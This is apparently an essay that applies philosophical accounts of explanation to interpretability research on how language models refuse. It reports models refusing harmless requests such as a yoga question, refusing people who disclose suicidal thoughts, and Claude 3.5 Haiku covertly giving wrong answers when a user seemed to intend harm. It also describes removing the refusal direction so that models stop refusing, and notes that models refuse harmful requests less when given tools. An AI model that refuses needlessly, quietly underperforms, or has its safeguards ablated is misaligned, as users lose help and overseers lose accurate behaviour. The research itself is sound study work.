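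Someone could answer one row completely and know nothing about the next. When people talk about the mechanism of refusal, they usually mean the second row, and even that answer depends on which request is used as the foil. If the foil is a request for a cake recipe, a pattern that only tracks the topic of drugs would distinguish the two requests, although it may have nothing to do with refusing. A request for a factual article about the same president's drug policy is a much better foil because it shares the topic but differs in harmfulness.

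Van Fraassen let the context determine what counts as relevant to an explanation. In his own story, a guest asks why a tower casts such a long shadow, and the host answers with its height and the angle of the sun. A servant then tells the guest that the builder made the tower that tall *so that* its shadow would reach a particular terrace. In that context, the shadow explains the tower's height. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that without some limit on relevance, anything can explain anything. If van Fraassen does impose a limit, they argued, he has to accept what he wanted to deny, that explaining is an objective virtue of a theory beyond fitting what people observe. The objection seems right as applied to refusal, because a questioner may choose the foil but doesn't decide whether something like the phase of the moon affected the reply.

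### What makes a difference

Causes are the obvious candidate for that limit, and philosophers have worked out in some detail what it takes to be one. J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagined that experts blame a house fire on a short circuit. They know the short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove would also have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, since the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. But together with those other conditions it was sufficient, and without it they would not have been. Mackie called such a cause an *INUS condition*: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, $A$ is an INUS condition of $P$ if, for some $X$ and $Y$,

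$$P \text{ occurs if and only if } (A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y,$$

and neither $A$ nor $X$ is enough alone.

For a refusal, $A$ might be a pattern of activity that marks the request as harmful. $X$ would include later layers that respond to the pattern and the absence of anything in the conversation that cancels it. $Y$ would cover every other route to a refusal, such as a request to summarize a file that the user forgot to attach. Saying that $A$ caused the refusal means that $A$ and $X$ were present and every route in $Y$ was absent. Mackie insisted that a person can know this without being able to specify $X$ or $Y$, and compared it to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who. A successful experiment on one component can therefore meet his standard for naming *a* cause of refusal, but a full explanation would also have to specify $X$ and $Y$.

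Mackie also noticed that causes depend on a background, which he called the *causal field*. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man has skin cancer now and didn't before, but not why he has it when other men with the same exposure don't. Similarly, if the field is Llama's responses to different requests, the weights can't explain why it refuses some requests and not others, because they are the same throughout.

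The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* covers the philosopher James Woodward's *interventionist* account alongside mechanistic ones. For Woodward, $A$ causes $P$ if some intervention on $A$ would change $P$, where an intervention is a change to $A$ that can affect $P$ only through $A$. On this account, an explanation should let people work out what would have happened if things had been different. An explanation of refusal would have to cover how the probability of "I cannot" falls as one weakens the pattern, whether strengthening it makes the model refuse to give a bread recipe, and what happens when two parts change at once.

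Neural networks suit this account unusually well, because a researcher can overwrite one activation and leave everything else at that point untouched. They also have redundant parts, which make the results hard to read. Take an invented model that computes

$$s = 3d + 3h - 2$$

and refuses when $s$ is above zero. Here $d$ is 1 if the request is defamatory and 0 otherwise, and $h$ does the same for hard drugs. On the heroin request both are 1, so $s = 4$. If a researcher sets $d$ to 0, $s$ is 1 and the model still refuses. The same happens with $h$. Only when both are 0 does $s$ fall to $-2$, and the model writes the article. A researcher who ablated one part at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

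Hempel and Mackie disagree about such cases. Hempel considered a copper rod that someone heats and stretches at the same time. He thought that either the heat or the stretching conclusively explains why the rod got longer, but that explaining why it lengthened by a certain amount takes both. Mackie considered a man whose heart is hit by two bullets at once, and said that people would hesitate to call either bullet the cause of death. Mackie's view is the better guide for refusal, because someone who hears that the invented model refused "because the request was defamatory" will expect it to accept a version without the defamation, and it won't. But Hempel's distinction between a change and its amount is also useful. Explaining why $s$ was above zero may take far fewer terms than explaining why it was exactly 4, which takes every term in the formula, including any number of tiny ones that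 a real network would add.

### Does more detail make it better?

If an explanation should identify what makes a difference, adding some details will make it worse, or at least no better. In a standard philosophical example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was scarlet" is true, but "because it was red" is more informative, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson card too. Similarly, a model may refuse the heroin article because it is defamatory, because it is harmful in some more general way, or because it mentions heroin. All three descriptions fit this one request, so to choose among them a researcher has to vary the request, or the activations, and see which changes affect whether the model refuses.

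Michael Strevens's *kairetic* account, another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's three, turns this into a procedure. One starts with a causal story detailed enough to guarantee the outcome, then deletes or blurs each detail as long as the story still guarantees it. The details that remain are the ones that made the difference. With Llama, one could start from the weights and the request, drop any neuron that could have taken any value without changing the refusal, and blur an activation of 2.71 to "somewhere above 1". This could leave a few dozen items or many millions, and nobody can tell which without trying it on a real model. Neurons would also have to be dropped with care, because the model might still refuse if either of two neurons took any value, but not if both did.

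Carl Craver, one of the best-known philosophers who favor mechanistic explanations, denies critics' charge that such philosophers think more detail is always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he grants that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists leave details out for good practical reasons. A mechanist can go further and make completeness relative to a contrast. An explanation of why Llama refused one request and answered another is then complete when it includes all the factors relevant to that difference, and adding irrelevant ones doesn't improve it. Under this *norm of relevance*, if ten attention heads matter to the contrast and a paper describes six, adding the other four would improve the explanation, but adding a table of all the neurons that behaved identically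 on both requests would not.

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, took a more generous view of completeness. He described an *ideal explanatory text*, which traces every cause of an event, at every level of analysis, with the laws that connect them. If time is infinitely divisible, such a text would be infinitely long. For the heroin refusal, it would include the electrical states of the chips, the arithmetic of every layer, whatever algorithm the arithmetic carries out, and Meta's reasons for training the model as it did. According to Railton, scientists don't aim to produce the whole text, only to be able in principle to produce any part of it that someone asks for. An actual explanation conveys *explanatory information* to the extent that it correctly answers questions about the ideal text. For example, "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains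 uranium" omits nearly all the physics but still gives a good deal of information.

This makes explanation a matter of degree. Railton wanted the text to cover every level, and researchers can already produce any part of it that concerns arithmetic. The gap in what people know about refusal is at the level of the algorithm, where researchers can produce only scattered parts of the text.

Railton also explained why statistics can be informative about a process that involves no chance. The molecules in a classical gas follow exact laws from an exact starting arrangement, yet physicists explain why the gas spreads evenly by showing that almost every starting arrangement leads to that result. This explanation leaves out each molecule's actual path, but it shows that the result barely depends on the details, which a list of paths would not make obvious. It would be similarly valuable to show that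 Llama refuses the heroin article under almost any small disturbance to its activations, because a recording of a single run does not contain that fact about the mechanism.

Actual chance puts a different limit on explanation. Railton imagined a weed surviving a dose of herbicide that gave it a 5% chance of survival. One can explain where the 5% came from and add that the plant was lucky, but there is nothing more to know. A chat program that picks its tokens at random is different, because computers normally generate "random" numbers by a fixed procedure. Someone with the starting number could explain why the model refused on this attempt and complied on the next. But that explanation would lie outside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restrict mechanistic interpretability to the model itself, which outputs only probabilities, and assign the sampling to the system around it. On their definition,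 a mechanistic explanation of Llama would be complete if it accounted for a 90% probability of refusing.

### Mechanisms, sketches and how things actually work

Much of the vocabulary for mechanistic explanation comes from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), a study of mechanisms in neurobiology and molecular biology. The paper defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. In a refusal, the start is the text of the request and the end is a high score for "I cannot". The entities might be attention heads, neurons or features, and the activities might include copying information from one position to another or suppressing a competing token. A complete description has no gaps, so someone who draws the mechanism as $A \to B \to C$ should be able to say what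 each arrow stands for.

It is unclear how far down a full explanation of refusal has to go. Machamer and colleagues observe that every field has a level at which its explanations stop, because nobody in the field finds the parts below it puzzling. Molecular biologists stop at molecules and chemical bonds and rarely mention quantum mechanics. Interpretability researchers don't go down to transistors, but they haven't settled on a level of their own. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls how best to divide up a network a core open problem, since neurons, parameters and attention heads often don't correspond to anything with a clear function. Mechanist philosophers require an explanation to describe the proper parts at the right level, but Franklin-Hall argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016) that they haven't given a standard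 for separating proper parts from arbitrary ones. Biologists can often rely on intuition instead, because cells and molecules are fairly easy to agree on, but it is harder to agree on whether a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space is a proper part.

A *mechanism sketch* is a mechanistic explanation with known gaps. The idea descends from Hempel, who thought that historians usually offer what he called explanation sketches. According to the passage quoted in *Explanation Sketches* (1965), these indicate the relevant laws and conditions only vaguely and suggest where further research should look. "Llama detects that the request is harmful, and this triggers a refusal" is a sketch, because "detects" and "triggers" stand in for steps that the speaker may not be able to describe. Machamer and colleagues contrast a sketch with a *schema*, which also leaves out detail that scientists can fill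 in when they need it. "DNA makes RNA makes protein" is a schema today, but it would have been a sketch if the speaker had no idea how RNA makes protein.

The history of that example also shows that an explanation can make sense and still be false. In the early 1950s, biologists wanted to know what orders the amino acids in a protein. The physicist George Gamow suggested that they fit into holes of different shapes along the DNA. James Watson moved the holes to RNA because evidence suggested that proteins form there. This mechanism could have ordered the amino acids, and it fit what people knew. Then other researchers found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, hardly varies between species whose DNA varies a great deal, so it couldn't have enough differently shaped holes to produce such different proteins. The actual mechanism involves a separate messenger RNA and chemical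 bonding between matching bases.

Machamer and colleagues distinguish accounts of how something could *possibly* work, how it *plausibly* works, and how it *actually* works. Watson's holes were a plausible account. Research on neural networks offers at least one good example of the difference. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. A person might do this by adding the digits and carrying. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves, and researchers understood this only after examining its internals. Adding and carrying would have been a complete, intelligible and correct account of how a system could get those answers, but not of how this network got them.

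The danger is probably greater with refusal, because the words people use for it suggest a mechanism. "The model recognized the request as harmful and declined" describes what a person would do, and it may or may not describe what Llama does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that an activation pattern represents something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use the information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so that inserting it where it doesn't belong makes the model err predictably. If a supposed harm pattern meets all three, "recognized as harmful" is more than a figure of speech. Recognition would still be only one step in a sketch, because the researcher would not yet know how the model computes the pattern from the words of the request.

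### A graph that predicts perfectly and that nobody can read

Suppose a laboratory produces a graph with 10,000 nodes and rules for how each node affects the others. Running the graph on any request gives the exact probability that Llama will refuse it. But nobody can follow the graph, and most of its nodes have no label. Has the laboratory explained refusal?

*Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By this definition, a laboratory with a 10,000-node graph that predicts Llama's refusals might at least understand them, but only if the graph gives it knowledge of Llama's mechanisms. The laboratory could have fitted the graph to Llama's replies without looking inside the model, in which case the graph would be a second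 network that happens to agree with the first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call such a graph *behaviorally* faithful, because its outputs match. For *explanatory* faithfulness, they require the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the model's intermediate activations, layer by layer. A graph fitted only to replies describes how refusal could work, but it does not explain Llama's refusals, however well it predicts them.

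Suppose instead that the graph is faithful in both ways, and that overwriting a node has the same effect as the corresponding change to Llama. Then the graph describes how refusal actually works. It also greatly compresses billions of weights, although it doesn't list every contributor. Hempel would not have objected that it is unreadable. He separated the logic of an explanation from whether it enlightens a particular person, and pointed out that a proof can be sound even if a beginner can't follow it. The graph nearly meets Railton's standard too, since researchers could look up any part of it on demand without holding the whole in mind.

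Machamer and colleagues would be less satisfied, because for them a mechanistic explanation makes a phenomenon intelligible in terms of parts and activities that a field already accepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly hold that explanations compress data in a way that helps people understand it, which they note a zip file does not do. Without this requirement that explanations aid understanding, their definition of explanatory faithfulness would make a copy of Llama's weights a perfect explanation of Llama, because all of its activations match.

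The graph could be useful even though no one could read all of it, because people seldom need to. To find out why Llama refused the heroin article but would write a factual one, a researcher could run the graph on both requests and look for a small set of nodes that reverses the outcome when swapped. A computer can try all of the roughly 50 million pairs of nodes, but not the more than 800 quadrillion sets of five, so the researcher would need a shortcut or some luck to find a set that size. Finding one would give the laboratory at least one short explanation of why the outcomes differed. If the five nodes had no labels, the explanation would be "node 4,417 rose and four others fell", and someone would still have to find out what node 4,417 responds to.

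So the fairest conclusion is that a faithful graph would be a complete explanation at the level of detail it describes, but one that nobody yet understands. People need different levels of detail for different purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and they add that one also has to choose how to measure precision. An account that correctly predicts refusal or compliance on 99% of ordinary requests might be useless to someone who needs a guarantee about the other 1%.

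Whether researchers could ever do better than the graph may depend on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalize. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a belief in human-understandable mechanisms as the field's guiding assumption, and adds that the field remains largely qualitative. For refusal, though, the conjecture could be true of some parts of the process and false of others. People might understand how a model gets from "this is harmful" to "I cannot", which could be a fairly simple step, but never find a readable account of how it recognizes defamation, nerve agents and every other kind of harm.

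## The refusal direction, and whether refusal is one mechanism or several

The best evidence that at least one step in refusal is simple comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who reported that a single direction in the residual stream mediates refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. A direction *mediates* refusal if harmful requests cause refusals by moving the activations along it.

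To find the direction, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations in each group, and took the difference:

$$r = \text{mean}(\text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\text{harmless}).$$

Suppose a model's residual stream contained only two numbers. Two harmful requests give the activations $(6, 3)$ and $(8, 7)$, and two harmless ones give $(2, 3)$ and $(4, 1)$. The averages are $(7, 5)$ and $(3, 2)$, so their difference is $r = (4, 3)$. Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. A new request with the activation $(6, 4)$ extends $0.8 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 4 = 7.2$ along this direction. The harmful average is at 8.6 and the harmless one at 3.6, so by this measure the new request is closer to the harmful average.

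Each layer and token position gives a different $r$. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts without changing much else, then tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Removing the direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B normally lists the health benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction added, it refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

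This is much stronger evidence than a correlation. The researchers tried both adding and removing the direction, on requests they hadn't used to find it, and got similar results in five model families trained in different ways. But they describe the paper as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to find such a direction. They also acknowledge that it's unclear what the direction represents, which might be harm, danger, or something people have no word for. They warn that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models, and the models they tested are now old and small.

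The paper shows that at least one such direction exists. The word "single" in its title suggests that there is only one, and researchers have since tested that in several ways.

### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization to search Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for directions that raise refusal when added and lower it when removed, with as little effect as possible on replies to harmless requests. The directions they found controlled refusal about as well as the difference of means or better, and had fewer side effects. For example, removing the difference of means lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the optimized direction lowered it only to 51.4. So the difference of means probably includes some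 things that have little to do with refusal.

They also looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Starting from $N$ perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, they considered every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

in which at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. They call this region a *concept cone*. With $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, it is the upper right quarter of the plane, which contains $(0.6, 0.8)$ and infinitely many other directions. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. If "single" means that no other direction has these effects, it is wrong.

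But a single mechanism can also produce a cone. Suppose a later layer adds the two coordinates, and the model refuses when the sum is above 3. A harmful request gives $(2, 2)$, so the sum is 4 and the model refuses. Removing either coordinate lowers the sum to 2, and the model answers. A harmless request gives $(0, 0)$, and adding 4 to either coordinate makes the model refuse. The two coordinates are perpendicular, and each passes both of the tests that Arditi and colleagues used, but they cause refusal through the same sum and threshold.

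Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. Suppose layer 10 writes a number along $b_1$ and layer 15 copies it to a perpendicular direction, $b_2$. Removing $b_1$ at layer 12 leaves layer 15 with nothing to copy, so the activation along $b_2$ disappears too. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions meet it if intervening on either one leaves the activations along the other unchanged, including in later layers. They found several directions that meet this criterion and control refusal, and concluded that refusal has several distinct mechanisms.

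Their finding rules out the copying explanation for these directions, but the model could still be adding the coordinates together. In the example with the threshold of 3, the two coordinates could be representationally independent and come from entirely separate computations, and a single final step would still combine them. Whether that counts as one mechanism or two depends on how much of the process "the mechanism" includes. It would be more useful to know where the model combines the separate computations.

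### Harmfulness and refusal

The formula for $r$ compares harmful requests with harmless ones and doesn't use whether the model refuses them. Chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful requests in these collections and answer nearly all of the harmless ones, so sorting the prompts by refusal would give almost the same two groups. The direction could therefore track harm, refusal or a mixture. To separate harm from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

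Zhao and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models have one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. As Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) summarize the work in *Minionese*, the harmfulness direction appears at the user's instruction, the refusal direction appears at the fixed marker tokens that follow it, and interventions show that the two can vary independently. If so, a model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or refuse without representing any harm. In the case of Gemma's reply about yoga, adding the direction might have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it might have made a refusal likely, after which the model produced the sort of reason that usually follows one.

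Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, studied the exceptions, which are harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared directions by their *cosine*, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Gemma 2 9B, they computed the usual direction from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The direction between refused and answered *harmful* requests had a cosine of about 0.47 with the usual one. For refused and answered *harmless* requests, the cosine was only about 0.10. The usual direction therefore captures little of what distinguishes Gemma's mistaken refusals from its ordinary answers. However, the estimate for mistaken refusals is less stable because Gemma makes few of them.

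*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with this separation between harm and refusal. The researchers estimated a direction for each wherever a model gave them enough examples of both outcomes. The cosines between the two directions were 76% to 97% of the highest value expected given the noise in the estimates. But they measured both directions in a late layer, at the last position before the reply, where a model may already have turned its representation of harm into a tendency to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found the separation at an earlier position. Both results could be right if harm and refusal start out separate and then become closely aligned.

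### Eleven reasons to decline

Joad and colleagues also studied refusals that have nothing to do with harm. They built 11 categories from four public collections of prompts. For each category, they computed a separate direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer. The table gives their results for Gemma. The middle column compares each direction with the one for general safety, and the last column gives the model's most common kind of reply to harmful requests when steered along that direction.

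| Requests used for the direction | Cosine with general safety | Most common reply under steering |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | cites safety or ethics (100%) |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | cites safety or ethics (88%) |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | cites safety or ethics (72%) |
| Other safety concerns | 0.66 | cites safety or ethics (56%) |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | cites safety or ethics (100%) |
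| Unsafe requests, compared with harmless ones that sound alarming | 0.63 | cites safety or ethics (60%) |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | cites safety or ethics (100%) |
| Questions with no definite answer | 0.31 | cites lack of ability (92%) |
| Tasks the model can't do | 0.30 | cites lack of ability (100%) |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 0.23 | cites lack of ability (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | says the request is unclear (76%) |

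The directions for two different categories typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between crime and hate speech, and the lowest was slightly below zero. Sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories, because directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines of about 0.95 or more. The safety categories formed one cluster, and the categories about ability and missing information formed another.

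A cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence that two categories share anything specific to refusal, because ten of the 11 directions start from the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and the harmless prompts were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the harmless corner would then be 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5. So a typical pair of categories differ from each other about as much as each differs from harmless requests, which supports the claim that these are different directions.

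#### Similar effects when steering

Despite these differences, steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often Gemma refused. The researchers used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that Gemma refused half of each kind without steering. At the main steering strength, it refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones across the 11 directions. The researchers describe this as a single control knob.

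The directions have similar effects partly because the steering was so strong. A model that refuses everything can't refuse more, so all effective directions look alike at that strength. At 60% of that strength, the crime direction made Gemma refuse every harmless prompt, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47%. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the near-identical effects are the high-strength limit of curves that differ at moderate strengths. The effects sometimes differed even at full strength. Steering Qwen along the incomplete-request direction left its refusal rates at about 50%, where they had started.

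The directions differed more in what kind of refusal they produced. When the researchers asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady and steered it along the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and wasn't capable of stealing. The pattern was weaker in the other models. In Llama, the second direction most often produced replies about safety, but these made up only 48% of the refusals it produced. Each figure comes from 25 prompts.

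#### Different effects when removing

If all refusals depended on one safety direction, removing it should stop them all. Joad and colleagues tested this on requests that Gemma normally refuses. Removing a safety direction stopped nearly all refusals in most of the safety categories, but by the researchers' own summary, roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories were still refused. Results for individual models and categories range from 11% to 49%. The Gemma figures, 34% to 45%, are the most reliable because the researchers selected the requests by how Gemma responded, and the figures don't show how many of them Llama and Qwen would have refused before the direction was removed.

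These numbers are evidence against both a single mechanism and fully separate ones. Removing the safety direction also stopped more than half of Gemma's refusals of non-safety requests, so "I can't see images" and "I won't help with that" apparently depend partly on the same mechanism in Gemma.

The choice of prompts also mattered. On a mixed set of requests that Gemma refuses, removing any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14% of the refusals, while removing a direction derived from a different selection of 32 harmful prompts stopped 76%. So adding nearly any of these directions can make Gemma refuse, but removing one rarely stops most refusals. A researcher who tested only whether adding a direction causes refusal would therefore find many "refusal directions" that Gemma doesn't need in order to refuse.

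#### Topic, and a shared core

The categories differ in subject as well as in the reason for refusing, so the directions might simply track subject. To check, Joad and colleagues had a language model sort the prompts into 18 subjects. Every category covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11 categories. The researchers then rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, and computed new directions. When they turned safety prompts into requests for something the model can't do, the new direction raised the number of replies citing lack of ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites toward safety raised the number of replies citing safety from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two other rewrites had no such effect. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The increase from 6 to 26 supports that well, but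 the other rewriting results are rather weak.

They use sparse autoencoders to explain the mixture of similarity and difference. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on answered ones. At the layer they used for steering, 893 features ranked in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. They call these features a shared core and think rarer features account for the different styles.

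A list of 1,000 features is very long for this purpose, because sparse autoencoders allow only a few features to be active at once and the researchers looked at only one token position. Many of the 1,000 may therefore hardly ever be active on either kind of request. Their differences would then be near zero in every category, which alone could put them in all 11 lists. The steering experiments are better evidence, because they used only the top ten features for each category and still raised refusal much more than random features did.

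Most plausibly, different reasons for declining start from different representations and share a later part of the process, which can still carry some information about the reason. However, the classifier these researchers used counted some requests for clarification as refusals. One example was Gemma's reply to a question about where to take a friend for dinner, which asked what food the friend liked. Some of the "refusals" in the non-safety categories may therefore be sensible clarifying questions.

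### Changing the wording but not the decision

If the kind of refusal can vary while the decision to refuse stays the same, some parts of a model might control only the wording. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports an example in which disabling about 50 neurons, or 0.014% of the MLP neurons in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, changed the format of its replies to 80% of 520 harmful prompts. The model complied with only three of the prompts, each time with a disclaimer.

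They had looked for neurons that affect the first word of the reply. Their measure is the average score of words that tend to open a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry", minus the average score of words that tend to open an answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". For each neuron $n$, they calculated

$$I_n = c_n \,\Delta a_n,$$

where $c_n$ is how strongly the neuron's output pushes this gap up or down, and $\Delta a_n$ is how much the neuron's activity changes when they alter the prompt. If $c_n = 0.2$ and the activity falls by 5, the neuron lowers the gap by 1.

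The formula counts only a neuron's direct effect on the scores and misses any effect an early neuron has through later layers. The method therefore favors neurons close to the output, which are the ones most likely to affect wording. The results also depend on the choice of refusal word. When the researchers picked an entirely different one, only 30% of the top neurons were the same.

These neurons help explain why Qwen opened its refusal one way rather than another, but not why it refused rather than complied. The researchers had first found that, for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts in three model families, the gap predicted whether the model would refuse. Yet changing the neurons behind the gap mostly did not change that decision. A measurement can predict a decision very well on ordinary prompts even if the decision doesn't depend on it.

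The result doesn't hold for every model. Refusal depended much less on a small set of MLP neurons in Llama, and disabling the neurons the researchers identified in Gemma had no effect on the gap.

### When the model can act

A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out when it has tools for tasks such as sending messages, editing files or searching databases. Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight open models the same harmful requests in both settings, and every model refused less often with tools. The drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points in Gemma 4 12B to 84.4 in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 94% of the requests in conversation and under 10% with tools. Part of the drop appeared when the models could see the tools, even if the researchers told them to reply in ordinary prose.

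The models' internal states still contained information about whether a tool request was harmful. The researchers computed a harm direction from conversations and used it to compare pairs of tool requests, one harmful and one harmless. Depending on the model, the harmful request scored higher in 76% to 91% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance. But the models represented harm somewhat differently in the two settings. The harm directions for conversations and tool requests had cosines of only 0.22 to 0.71, while two estimates from the same setting had cosines of 0.94 to 0.99.

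What changed more was how the models used the information. One can describe refusal roughly as a threshold: the model refuses when

$$\hat{r} \cdot x > \tau,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold. With tools, the threshold was higher in all eight models. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in conversation at similar scores. This comparison assumes that a given score means the same thing in both settings, which is doubtful when the directions themselves differ. The researchers also had to measure compliance differently, by checking for tool calls in one setting and asking another model to judge the reply in the other.

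Still, the result limits what the direction can explain. Two requests can have the same harm score and get different responses because the rest of the model is in a different state. In Mackie's terms, the score is one part of a sufficient condition, and giving the model tools changes the other parts.

### Other languages

Ifebi and colleagues describe something similar across 18 languages in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They build on a finding by Wang and colleagues (2025) that refusal directions transfer between languages, so a direction from English also works in others. The models still refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with less training text. For many of these languages, a simple classifier could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the models' activations, but the activations often didn't extend far enough along the English refusal direction to trigger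 a refusal. In the languages with the least training text, the activations for harmful and harmless requests differed much less clearly.

They write that in the first case the model internally encodes the request as harmful but doesn't turn this into a refusal. The evidence is a little weaker than that, because successful classification is only the lowest level of evidence on Shi and colleagues' scale. The model may never use the information that the classifier finds. To show that it does, someone would have to change the harm signal in one of these languages and see whether anything else in the model's behavior changes.

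### Disclosures of suicidal thoughts

People who tell a model they are having suicidal thoughts are usually looking for support, not asking for anything harmful, but models sometimes refuse to engage. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, asked whether these refusals depend on the same direction as refusals of harmful requests. They computed a refusal direction from general instructions that excluded anything about suicide or self-harm, then studied its effect in two models that refuse such disclosures relatively often.

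The direction predicted which disclosures the models would refuse, and removing it nearly eliminated explicit refusals. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, these fell from 20–31%, depending on the source of the posts, to at most 0.7%. The samples overrepresent posts that the model had refused. Removing a random direction had little effect. So a direction found using ordinary harmful requests also contributes to refusing people in distress, which is good evidence that it matters well beyond those requests.

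Removing the refusal direction did not always eliminate everything that people might call refusal. When Goel and colleagues also counted replies that only referred the person elsewhere or were too generic to engage with the request, the refusal rate after removal was still 10–19% in Phi-4-mini, but almost zero in Llama 3.1 8B.

Removing the refusals also usually made the replies worse. The researchers had another model check each reply for problems such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. The share of replies with at least one problem rose in five of six comparisons. For posts from a Reddit support forum, it rose from 45% to 71% in Phi-4-mini. The replies also became less likely to mention the risk of suicide. By contrast, giving the models instructions that clinicians had helped write reduced both refusals and problems. Because a model judged the replies,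 these results can't establish how a person in crisis would experience them.

Another experiment separates the instructions' effect on refusals from their effect on the quality of replies. In Phi-4-mini, the clinicians' instructions moved the activations back along the refusal direction. When the researchers reversed only that movement, refusals of the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had problems, far below the original 45%. The instructions must have improved the replies mostly through something other than that movement. In Llama, random changes of the same size reduced refusals about as much as movement along the refusal direction did, so the direction may have had no special role in how the instructions worked in that model.

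### Wrong answers instead of refusals

A model can also withhold something without openly declining. Researchers at Anthropic studied a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku in November 2025 and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. The model correctly answered all 129 of the two-option multiple-choice questions they wrote. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

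The model still seemed to represent the correct answer. A feature normally active on correct answers was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The researchers traced the errors to attention heads that usually copy the correct option forward. A feature they labeled "refuse and redirect" interacted with harm detection features to reduce these heads' attention to the correct option. Suppressing that feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

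Guessing between two options would give 50% accuracy, and reliably choosing the wrong one would give almost 0%, so 48.1% looks more like a model that has lost access to the answer than one that deliberately picks the wrong one. This fits the researchers' finding that the two options often received similar attention. They also found the harm features harder to control than the refusal feature. Suppressing a harm detection feature on the correct answer didn't reliably help, but increasing it on the *wrong* answer raised accuracy to 81%.

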